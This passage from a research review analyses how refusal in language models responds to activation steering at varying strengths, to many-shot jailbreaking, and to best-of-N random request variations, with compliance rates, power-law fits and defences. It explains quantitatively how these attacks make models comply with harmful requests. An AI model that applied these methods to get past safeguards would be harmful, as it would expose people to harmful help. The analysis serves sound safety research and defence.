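Most of the experiments described so far removed a signal completely or added it at one strength. To learn whether a model shifts gradually from complying to refusing or switches abruptly, researchers add or subtract a direction at several strengths and record how often the model refuses at each one.

### One request at a time

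Suppose an experimenter puts ten requests to a steered model ten times each, and the model refuses 50 times out of 100. If each request has its own sharp threshold, the model will refuse some requests every time and others never. If refusal is graded, it will refuse many requests only some of the time, such as four or six times out of ten. Steering slightly harder toward refusal would then make the model always refuse one or two more requests if thresholds are sharp, or add a few refusals spread across many requests if refusal is graded. If all requests shared one sharp threshold, the total would jump from 0 to 100 between two neighbouring steering strengths. Sharp thresholds that differ between requests can average out to a smooth curve, so distinguishing them from graded refusal requires counting refusals for each request.

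Few studies publish those counts. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) sampled ten or twenty answers to every prompt, and for one test they picked prompts that each model refused about half the time. Chance enters only when the model picks its words, so its activations at the end of a given prompt are the same on every try. If a two-state variable had already determined by then whether the model would refuse, it would refuse every time or never. A switch could still exist, but the words the model happens to write would have to set it.

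### Eleven directions at increasing strength

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives refusal rates at four strengths for each of its 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B. At the lowest strength, the model already refused 89% to 97% of the requests that called for refusal, so the curves for harmless requests are more informative. Four of them show the range:

| Direction added | Strength 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
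|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 22% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

Refusal rates rise steeply with the strength of the directions for safety and content policy, and more slowly with the others. None of the 11 curves falls at any point. Under the single-scale model, a weaker direction should produce the same curve as a stronger one, stretched along the strength axis. The hate-speech direction at strength 30 and the direction for questions that treat the model as a person at 60 produce nearly equal refusal rates, which fits this prediction, but four strengths are too few to compare the full curves.

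The starting point of these curves is uncertain. The paper gives the unsteered refusal rate as 50% for both kinds of request, because Joad's team built the test set from equal numbers of requests that the model had previously refused and answered. If the model really did refuse 50% of harmless requests without steering, a small push towards refusal cut that rate to between 20% and 29%. The 50% figure probably describes how the team assembled the set, not what the model did when they ran it again. The team did measure Llama-3-8B without steering, and it refused 44% of the requests that called for refusal and 26% of the harmless ones.

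Pushing Llama along the general safety direction raised its refusal rate on requests that called for refusal from 44% to 49% at a strength of 0.5, 58% at 1 and 99% at 2.5. On harmless requests, the rate rose from 26% to 29%, 31% and 100% at the same strengths. Most of the change came between 1 and 2.5, where the team reports no measurements, so it could have been gradual or sudden. The choice of requests may also have affected these results. If most requests started far from the boundary between refusal and compliance, a small push would change few responses, and the refusal rate would climb only when the push was large enough to make Llama refuse requests it had previously answered.

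The effect of steering also depends on how often the signal is added, not only on its strength. When the team steered with sparse-autoencoder features, adding them at every token took less strength than adding them at every second or third token, but the curves kept much the same shape.

### Thresholds that differ by topic

Frank varied the strength of a direction for politically sensitive content in Qwen3-8B, using eight questions on each of 15 topics that are sensitive in China. Without steering, the model consistently refused only the questions about Tiananmen Square. As Frank subtracted the direction in steps of 5, the refusal rate for those questions fell steadily from 100% to 0% by a strength of 35. However, each of the eight questions accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so the rate would fall the same way if the model stopped refusing each question abruptly, at different strengths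 for different questions.

He then added the direction to ordinary questions that had the same form as the sensitive ones but were not about China. At strengths up to 50, refusals reached 75% for the questions matched to Xinjiang and to the Communist Party's internal politics, and 50% for those matched to China's internet censorship. The model never refused the questions matched to Hong Kong and Falun Gong, but slanted its answers instead.

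Different thresholds are compatible with a single scale, because some questions may start further from refusal than others. The slanted answers are harder to explain, because a scale that runs only from complying to refusing cannot account for a third kind of behaviour. This part of the evidence is rough, since three language models assigned the labels. A human audit estimated that their labels separated refusals from non-refusals with 96.8% accuracy for Qwen, but undercounted refusals, at 4.7% overall compared with a corrected figure of 7.9%. The audit did not check the labels at each strength.

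### Full doses and half doses in eight models

Zhang and colleagues used a more natural unit of dose. They compared a model's activations when a prompt ended with a harm-related word and when it ended with a neutral word. The harm-related word made refusal more likely, even though it had nothing to do with the request. The average difference in activations gave the direction, and adding it at full length counted as a dose of 1. The team added it only while the model read the prompt, at two token positions just before the answer, which is a much lighter intervention than steering at every token.

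They tested eight models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. A dose of −1.5, applied to prompts with the harm-related word, lowered refusal by 9 to 28 percentage points. A dose of +1.5 on the original prompts raised it by 4 to 39 points. Half of each dose always moved refusal in the same direction but by less. When they resampled their data to estimate uncertainty, this ordering held at least 99% of the time in every model.

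For Qwen3.5-4B they measured ten doses on 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful. These are the published rates, with the log-odds of refusing worked out from them:

| Dose | Refusal | Log-odds of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| +1.0 | 93.9% | 2.73 |
| +0.5 | 91.0% | 2.31 |
| 0 | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| −0.5 | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| −3.0 | 67.1% | 0.71 |

The log-odds of refusal rise almost linearly with dose, by about half a unit for each unit of dose. The model already refused 88.6% of these prompts, which left little room for an increase. This makes the direction seem much better at removing refusal than at adding it when the change is measured in percentage points, with a loss of 21.5 points at one end of the dose range and a gain of 6.2 at the other.

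The harmful prompts give a better test. At a dose of −3, refusal of 655 harmful prompts fell only from 98.6% to 94.5%, about a fifth of the fall on harmless ones. In log-odds, however, the falls are almost equal, 1.4 for the harmful prompts and 1.3 for the harmless ones. The single-scale model predicts this because it assumes the same push acts on requests with different starting points. The match may be partly luck, because the language model complied with so few harmful prompts that a handful of different answers would noticeably change the 1.4. Both figures are also calculated from average refusal rates, so they can differ from the average change in log-odds across individual prompts.

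### Collapse and rebound

No signal can grow forever without harming the model. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measured where this happens by steering with the direction that a single neuron writes to the residual stream. Each later layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so the length of the vector matters less than where it points. If *g* is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the original one, and the two are perpendicular, then

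alignment with the added direction = *g* / √(1 + *g*²)

The alignment is 0.45 at *g* = 0.5, 0.71 at 1, 0.89 at 2 and 0.97 at 4. Doubling the dose nearly doubles the alignment when the dose is small but hardly changes it when the dose is large. A dose-response curve can therefore flatten at the top for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Liu describes three ranges of dose: a low one with no effect, a middle one where the behaviour changes and the text stays coherent, and a high one where the output collapses into repetition or scrambled text. Some behaviours change abruptly at the start of the middle range. One neuron switched a model from addition to multiplication, and another from English to Chinese, at an alignment of about 0.3. Refusal, by contrast, changed gradually and only partially, with half the effect at about 0.45.

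The theory behind these ranges predicts collapse better than control, and the point at which refusal changes still has to be measured. In seven of eight models, the output collapsed at an average *g* of 1.4 to 1.8. In Gemma-3 it collapsed at 0.31, an alignment of 0.30, before refusal was expected to change. Liu predicted the collapse point of 15 further neurons in advance, with an average error of 0.14 in alignment. Predictions of whether each neuron could change refusal while the text stayed coherent were right for 11 of the 15, but answering "yes" every time would have been right for 10.

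Refusal can also fall again when steering towards refusal becomes too strong. Joad's team steered Llama with averages of ten sparse-autoencoder features. With the features for incomplete requests, Llama refused 97% of the requests that called for refusal at a strength of 1.0, 92% at 1.1 and 77% at 1.2. With the hate-speech features, it refused 98%, 99% and 86% at the same strengths. Refusal is lower without steering, so these curves form an inverted U. The paper's text describes refusal as rising steadily with feature strength, which is true of its Gemma results but not of these Llama results.

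Strengthening the features for incomplete requests made Llama refuse 95% of harmless requests at a strength where its refusal of other requests had fallen to 77%. With the features for help with crimes, it refused 98% of harmless requests and 59% of the others. If strengthening a feature moved all requests equally along a single scale, Llama could not refuse harmless requests more often than requests it was already more likely to refuse. Either the change affects the two kinds of request differently, or the classifier is misreading some of the answers. Strong steering may have garbled some refusals so that the classifier missed them, although it still recognised refusals of nearly all the harmless requests at the same strength. The refusal rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

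### Separating refusal from general damage

Damage to a model can look like an increase or decrease in refusal. If the model starts writing nonsense, an evaluator that searches for refusal phrases will find none and may count the answer as compliance. If the model gets stuck repeating an apology, the same evaluator will count a refusal.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues added a random direction of the same length as the real one, and refusal changed by at most 2 points. But a random direction usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful one of equal length, so they also lengthened the random direction until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the real one did. This required making it 1.7 to 4.7 times as long. The real direction still removed more refusal in all eight models, but sometimes only slightly more. In Qwen3.5-27B, it removed 25 points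 and the random one about 14. More than half of the apparent effect in that model might therefore come simply from disturbing the model, although one random direction per model is a small sample.

Coherence checks catch the most obvious damage. Liu counted a change in behaviour only if the text remained varied, measured for English by the share of neighbouring word pairs that were not repeats. Experimenters also need to test a range of doses, because a single large dose may only make the text collapse. Based on such a test, Liu had expected one neuron only to damage the text, but found that lower doses changed refusal while the text stayed coherent.

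A model can write fluently and still be impaired, so a third check is to test unrelated abilities. At all ten doses, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on school mathematics stayed within 0.9 points of normal, and its ability to follow instructions did not decline. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain why its refusal rate fell.

These checks don't show that a model gives harmful help once it stops refusing. On a separate set of harmful prompts, the harmfulness of Qwen's answers, scored from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.035 of its starting value at every dose. Liu likewise found that steering could produce fluent answers with no refusal and no usable harmful content. Refusal rates and the harmfulness of answers may therefore follow quite different curves as the dose changes.

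### Whether larger models are harder to move

Five of Zhang and colleagues' models belong to the same family, which makes them the most useful recent comparison by size. The table shows the refusal removed at a dose of −1.5, and how far this exceeded the effect of the random direction matched for disturbance:

| Qwen3.5 model | Refusal removed | Lead over matched random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 10 points | 6 points |
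| 2 billion | 28 points | 30 points |
| 4 billion | 27 points | 27 points |
| 9 billion | 22 points | 11 points |
| 27 billion | 25 points | 11 points |

The first column shows no steady decline with model size, and the smallest model changed least. The second column suggests that the part of the effect specific to this direction is weaker in the two largest models than in the two middle ones. Five models with one matched control each cannot establish a trend.

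The answer also depends on the unit of dose. A dose of 1 is a vector of length 0.9 in the smallest model and 42.6 in the largest. An experimenter who added a vector of the same length to both could mistakenly conclude that the large model barely responds, when the vector was tiny relative to that model's own signals.

The effect of model size on removing refusal seems to vary with the model family and the intervention. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction without a system prompt, the two larger Llama-2 models complied less than the smallest, while the Qwen models showed no such decline. In Winninger's tests of the newer Qwen 3 reasoning models, removing one direction worked much less well at 8 and 14 billion parameters than in smaller versions. The Llama-2 pattern is therefore a poor guide to how size affects newer models.

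Model size matters more consistently when the intervention targets a single component. In Frank's four pairs of smaller and larger models, the strongest attention head's effect was 1.3 to 57 times smaller in the larger model. He measured the probability of an ordinary answer and did not measure refusal directly, but the result is consistent with larger models spreading the signal over more heads. A direction combines the contributions of all these heads, so intervening on it could remain effective even if each head mattered less.

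### Smooth curves and the number of mechanisms

The measured curves rule out a switch that flips at the same signal strength for every request. They also favour a graded variable over a set of sharp thresholds, mainly because some individual prompts are refused about half the time and because equal changes in the signal's strength shift the log-odds of refusal by roughly equal amounts. Neither result shows how many mechanisms produce refusal.

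Take one model with a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time, and another with two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. Both comply with 1% of harmful requests. Now let steering add 1 to the log-odds of failure per unit of dose in the first model, and 0.7 for each safeguard in the second:

| Dose | Compliance with one safeguard | Compliance with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
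| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 4 | 36% | 42% |
| 6 | 80% | 78% |

The curves are never more than about 6 points apart at these doses. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need several hundred requests and would have to know in advance how strongly the steering acts on each safeguard. Telling one mechanism from two requires weakening the safeguards separately, which steering along a direction they share cannot do.

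## How compliance grows with the number of examples in the prompt

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but many-shot prompting requires only the ability to send a long prompt. The prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, followed by the real request. Language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. With enough examples, a model may continue the pattern instead of refusing, so a user can vary the pressure to comply by changing the number of examples.

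### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, published the founding study of how this dose works. They found that the effect of the examples follows a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = *C* *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, and P is the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer. The average is taken over many requests. The negative log-likelihood, on the left, falls towards 0 as the harmful answer becomes certain. *C* is the part of it that examples can remove, measured at *n* = 1. Each doubling of *n* multiplies that part by 2^(−α), so it shrinks faster when α is larger. *K* is what would remain after an unlimited number of examples.

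When *K* is 0, the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. *C* sets the height of the line, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and α sets its slope. Take a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the harmful answer, with *K* at 0. The table shows the probability of "yes":

| | 1 example | 16 | 64 | 256 | Examples needed for 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 4, α = 0.5 | 1.8% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 64 |
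| *C* = 2, α = 0.5 | 13.5% | 61% | 78% | 88% | 16 |
| *C* = 8, α = 0.5 | 0.03% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 256 |
| *C* = 4, α = 0.25 | 1.8% | 14% | 24% | 37% | 4,096 |

If *C* falls from 4 to 2, the model reaches 61% compliance with a quarter as many examples. Doubling *C* to 8 makes the model look far safer on short prompts, but it still reaches 61% with four times as many examples. Halving α has a much larger effect on long prompts, and at α = 0 adding examples would have no effect.

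Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of the probability of a harmful answer with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot). This is an approximation, because the formula has no finite value at *n* = 0. They also tried a version of the formula that levels off at small *n*, which fitted short prompts better.

### Results in the models of the time

By the paper's own summary, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The detailed results are less uniform. Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model at the time, complied with these shares of harmful requests:

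| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

In a separate test of whether Claude would insult a user who had asked something harmless, about 8 examples were enough to pass 50%.

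The log-odds of complying rise more gradually than the percentages in the table, which seem to show a threshold somewhere after 8 examples. Between 32 and 205 examples, the log-odds rose by an average of about 0.9 to 1.2 per doubling, depending on the category, although single doublings added anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7. When compliance is near 0%, increases of that size barely change the percentage. The single-scale model can fit this pattern if the push from examples grows more slowly than their number, as it does in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

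Anil and colleagues also asked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers. The researchers found similar power laws when they ran six harmless tests of knowledge and reasoning on the base model behind Claude 2.0. They concluded that many-shot prompting probably works through ordinary in-context learning.

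Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, with a larger exponent α. This may not hold for every task. On two harmless tests, results from an older family of models fit a law in which model size changed only the floor, not the exponent.

Changing the dialogue format moved the intercept but hardly changed the slope. The topic of the examples could matter more. Examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude comply with deceptive requests, but examples from a broad mixture of other topics did. If each example simply pushed one general "comply" variable, the discrimination examples should have worked too.

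### Safety training and the exponent

For the structure of refusal, the most important experiments followed the curve during training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised *C*, so a harmful answer became less probable on a short prompt. Neither reduced α. (One caption describes the intercept as falling, but the main text and the lower zero-shot probability both imply a rise.)

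The team then trained models specifically against the attack, using harmless answers to prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. Again *C* rose and α barely moved. Training could flatten a curve in principle, because once the model had learned to give harmless answers, examples of them no longer made such answers more likely. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that fine-tuning had "merely delayed" the attack.

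These results suggest that refusal is an initial bias that enough contrary evidence can outweigh. In the single-scale model, safety training would lower the starting point *b*, but each example would still shift the model toward compliance by the same amount. If a second safeguard blocked each request with 90% probability regardless of the examples, the probability of a harmful answer could never exceed 10%, and *K* would be at least 2.3. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in *K* during training.

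However, their measure is poorly suited to finding such a safeguard. In the training experiments, the harmful answers were written passages, and the negative log-likelihood, which adds up the improbability of every token, ran into the hundreds. Refusing 99% of the time adds only 4.6 to that total. Most of the rest depends on how predictable the wording is, and examples teach wording as well as compliance. The unchanged slope may therefore partly show that a model can still copy a style of writing after safety training. In the targeted reinforcement learning, even the harmless test answers became less probable, which the team attributes to a mismatch between those answers and the model's new way of writing.

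The compliance rates avoid this problem, and they limit how strong a second safeguard could have been. Claude 2.0 answered 73% of deceptive requests when the prompt contained 205 examples, so a safeguard unaffected by the examples could have blocked at most 27% of them. For violent or hateful requests, such a safeguard could have blocked up to 61%, and compliance was still rising.

### Refusal as a prior

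Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea of an initial bias into a formula. They treat the model as a learner that considers several possible behaviours and uses the prompt to work out which one it should continue. The prior is the weight that each behaviour has before any examples. Bayes' theorem then raises the weight of whichever behaviours make the examples more probable. With only two behaviours, a harmful one and a safe one, this gives

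odds of harmful behaviour = prior odds × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(*mn*)

P⁺ is the probability of a typical harmful example under the harmful behaviour, and P⁻ is its probability under the safe one. The number *m* measures how much the model learns from each example. The full law predicts the next answer by taking a weighted average of what the two behaviours would produce.

Suppose that the harmful behaviour has a prior of 1%, that each example is 1.2 times as probable under it as under the safe behaviour, and that *m* is 1. The odds of the harmful behaviour start at 1 to 99 and become about even after 25 examples. If safety training cuts the prior a hundredfold, to 0.01%, reaching even odds takes about 51 examples, which is 26 more. In the power law, by contrast, raising *C* multiplies the number of examples needed. Under the Bayesian law, training would stop the attack completely only if it changed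 the probabilities the model assigns to examples under each behaviour, so that harmful examples became equally probable under both.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers trained on text from five artificial sources, so that they knew the true priors. Each source was a random process with its own statistical pattern, and all five were equally common. The fitted priors were also roughly equal. They then trained the models to favour one source and tried to bring back the others with examples in the prompt. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left what the models had learned about each source mostly intact. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted.

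Direct preference optimization fitted this description less well. It changed what the models had learned about every source, including the favoured one, and all the laws fitted worse as training went on. Developers use this method to teach refusal, so it is unsafe to assume that safety training can only change a prior.

The table compares the Bayesian law with other laws. Each figure is the typical prediction error as a share of the average probability, so lower is better. The middle column shows each law's error in predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

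| Law | Artificial data, whole curve | Artificial data, predicted from first 5% | Seven chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Power law that levels off at small *n* | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve in log *n* | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law extrapolated best on the artificial data. On chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

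The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower priors for harmful behaviour than the base version, but with enough examples the weight of that behaviour still approached its maximum. This finding agrees with Anil and colleagues' result, but it comes from one pair of models and depends on the fitted law.

Taken literally, the two-behaviour law fits Claude 2.0 badly. Under that law, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds, so each doubling of the number of examples should add twice as much as the one before. On deceptive requests, Claude's log-odds rose by 1.3 between 16 and 32 examples, by 0.9 between 32 and 64, and by 0.6 between 64 and 128. Averaging over requests with different priors could explain some of this flattening, as could later examples repeating information from earlier ones.

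Harmless tasks offer a more direct check, because researchers can calculate exactly what a Bayesian learner would do. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found that models sometimes switched from correct answers to wrong ones as consistent examples accumulated. A Bayesian learner can do that too, but only while a wrong hypothesis is still plausible. More tellingly, the largest Qwen3.5 model in the comparison was 0.30 more accurate than the smallest but only 0.04 closer to the Bayesian reference, so a model can evidently get better at learning from examples without becoming much more Bayesian.

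### Attempts to flatten the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) challenged the conclusion that training cannot reduce the exponent. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations that mixed ordinary exchanges with many-shot prompts ending in a proper refusal or a polite answer. They also tested input sanitization, in which the provider removes the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so that invented exchanges look less like real ones.

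On the insult test, the slope of the curve went from −0.013 to 0.001, practically flat. It also became flat or slightly positive on two of the three sets of harmful requests. On the third, with sanitization in place, it went from −0.022 to −0.013 after fine-tuning, so examples still had some effect. With 48 examples in the prompt, two model judges rated only 3% and 4% of the original model's written answers on the insult test as appropriate, compared with 97% and 100% after training.

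Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues failed because their training data included prompts with altered markers. Prompt length may be another reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 65 and tested on no more than 48, so their model was never tested on a longer prompt than it had trained on. The flat slope shows that training can remove the effect within the range of lengths used in training. It doesn't show what would happen at 500 examples, which would not have fitted in the 8,192-token window they used.

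After fine-tuning, the model learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Anil and colleagues had worried that blocking many-shot prompting might damage in-context learning in general, but at least in this small model, training could weaken one kind of learning from examples without weakening another.

Other defences add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusal before a 205-example attack, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the prompt cut the rate to 2%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one example of a refusal and found that its effect depended heavily on its position. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance was 63.5% without the defence, 58.0% with the refusal at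 the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final request.

One refusal can cancel 32 harmful answers, and its effect depends on its position, so the examples do not act as equally weighted pieces of evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal is this strong because its push is concentrated in one direction, while harmful examples push in scattered ones. A simpler possibility is that the model gives great weight to whatever comes last in the prompt.

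Chen and colleagues also tracked how the activations for a fixed harmful request changed as they added examples. In Llama and Qwen models, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones, with the averages for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples falling in that order. This suggests a graded internal change rather than a sudden one, although their chart reduces thousands of dimensions to two. They interpret the movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning. But their formula averages the examples' contributions instead of adding them, so by itself it doesn't explain why more examples of the same kind should move the activations further.

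### Measurements on newer models

By the end of 2025, some models resisted these prompts much better. In Chen and colleagues' tests without a defence, compliance at 256 examples reached only 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, though it still rose with the number of examples. (Some of the paper's other baselines are uncertain, since it gives both 22.0% and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B at 32 examples.)

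The number of examples is an imperfect measure of dose because adding examples also lengthens the prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites earlier findings that long, harmless text can weaken safety behaviour by itself. In its own tests, a protective system prompt lost its effect as the context grew and eventually did worse than no system prompt, while steering applied at every token remained effective. Experiments therefore need to separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of their length.

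Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, did this by mixing examples of harmful requests answered with examples of harmless requests answered. They used 1,404 harmful test requests and fitted

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(*harmful examples* + 1) + β₂ log(*harmless examples* + 1)

If the examples taught only "the assistant complies", both kinds should have the same effect, and β₂ should equal β₁. If length alone weakened refusal, β₂ should at least be positive. The results differed between models:

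| Model | β₂ | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Less harmful compliance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Less harmful compliance |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | None detectable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly more harmful compliance |

For Gemma, adding 31 harmless examples would lower the log-odds of compliance by about 0.7, which would reduce compliance from 50% to 33%. These examples made the prompt longer but made Gemma and Llama less likely to comply, so length alone cannot explain why refusal weakens in these models. The order of the examples also mattered, which the simple Bayesian law does not account for. Rearranging the same 64 examples changed Gemma's compliance by up to 35 percentage points, and examples nearer the request had more influence.

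Across intermediate versions of OLMo, the effect of harmless examples (β₂) changed during preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. After preference training it was −0.011, and it stayed there through reinforcement learning. Preference training had changed how the model responded to harmless examples as well as its starting willingness to comply. This is evidence against treating safety training purely as a change of intercept, but it doesn't establish whether harmful examples also had less effect.

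GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied even with 128 examples. Its compliance curve looks flat, but the examples might still be raising the log-odds of compliance from a very low starting point. Measuring the probabilities of harmful answers, as Anil and colleagues did, would show whether this is happening.

Dai and Patel also began every example answer with the same phrase to see whether models would copy it. When the phrase was an agreeable one, Llama used it in 51.5% of its refusals and Gemma in only 0.1%, although Gemma used it in 52.1% of the answers in which it complied. Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides everything else learned from the examples, whereas Llama's format and compliance are determined separately. That would make Gemma's refusal more switch-like in its effect on the text. It is weak evidence of how refusal is triggered in Gemma, because the model's compliance rate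 changed gradually as the mixture of examples changed.

### What the exponent can reveal

A power law alone is weak evidence about how refusal works, because systems with no refusal mechanism also follow power laws. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits power laws to models that learn from examples in video. In one test, error fell by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubled.

Very simple mechanisms can produce power-law curves. Anil and colleagues describe a toy model in which a single attention head averages one vector from each example. As the number of examples *n* grows, the average varies less, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The toy model contains nothing that corresponds to refusal, and it doesn't explain why larger Claude models had larger exponents.

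Many abrupt changes can also add up to a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives one for a learner that meets a few situations often and many others rarely. If the *k*-th most common situation has a probability proportional to *k*^(−(1+β)), the exponent of the learning curve is β / (1 + β). With β = 1, the exponent is 0.5, so four times as many examples halve the share still unlearned. This share would decline smoothly even if the learner mastered each situation in a single step. The exponent can therefore depend more on the variety of situations in the data than on anything inside the learner.

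Changes in a curve are more informative than its shape. If an intervention on the model reduced α for harmful examples but not for harmless tasks, as Ackerman and Panickssery's training apparently did, the two kinds of learning must differ somewhere in the network. A safeguard that examples cannot weaken should keep the refusal rate above some minimum. Researchers could look for that minimum by using yes-or-no answers and prompts long enough for the curve to level off. Claude 2.0's compliance with harmful requests was still rising at 205 examples, the longest prompts in that test.

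## How compliance grows with repeated attempts

Adding examples to a prompt changes what the model reads, and with it the chance that the model complies. Repeating a request leaves the model's resistance as it was and simply gives chance more opportunities. If a model complies with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it refuses all *N* attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

At *p* = 1%, the model has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts.

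An attempt may repeat the request exactly, so that only the model's random choice of words differs, or it may vary the request at random. If a refusal switch is already set when the model starts writing, only varying the request can change whether the model complies.

### A power law in the number of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that random variations of a harmful request eventually succeed on many models. The success rate roughly followed a power law:

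−log(share of requests answered at least once) = *a* *N*^(−*b*)

This looks like the many-shot law, except that the logarithm comes after averaging over requests instead of before. Once the model has answered most requests, the left side of the equation nearly equals the share of requests it has refused on every attempt. From then on, making ten times as many attempts divides that share by about 10^*b*.

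In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues fitted the formula to Hughes and colleagues' data on models from 2024. For GPT-4o, *a* was 3.64 and *b* was 0.395, which implies success on about 3% of requests after one attempt, 55% after 100 and 91% after 10,000. The exponent *b* ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini.

### A spread of difficulty

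The power law is puzzling because (1 − *p*)^*N* falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual requests do follow the exponential formula. The slower decline appears only in the average across requests, because some requests are far harder than others.

Suppose that half of a set of requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.1% chance. The table compares the share still refused with that for a set in which every request has the same average chance, 5.05%:

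| Attempts | Half at 10%, half at 0.1% | All at 5.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 18% | almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | almost 0% |

The two sets look identical after one attempt. After 100 attempts, the model has answered nearly all the easy requests in the mixed set, and the hard ones keep the average refusal rate up.

A mix of two difficulty levels can resemble a power law only for a while, and between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts the share still refused collapses in the mixed set too. For the power law to last, the set must include ever harder requests. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the exponent is *b* exactly when the density of requests with a success chance per attempt near *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) as *p* approaches 0. For example, if the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share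 still refused after *N* attempts is 1/(*N* + 1), and the exponent is 1. A smaller exponent means that more requests have a success chance near zero.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it answered every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

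The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers produce the required spread by deliberately choosing problems of varied difficulty. They found the same power law when small Pythia models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems, so this power law, like the many-shot one, is not evidence of a refusal mechanism.

Repeating individual requests gives more direct evidence of the spread. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models consistently refused most harmful prompts, but 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got different outcomes across five runs at a standard level of randomness. Some of these differences were noise, since 5% to 12% of prompts varied even when the model always chose its most probable word. Five runs are also too few to measure the chance of compliance for the hardest requests. A request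 with a 0.1% chance per attempt would be refused all five times in 99.5% of tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the requests most likely to succeed. Many requests had a success chance between zero and 1%, and the highest chance in a set grew predictably with the number of requests in it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

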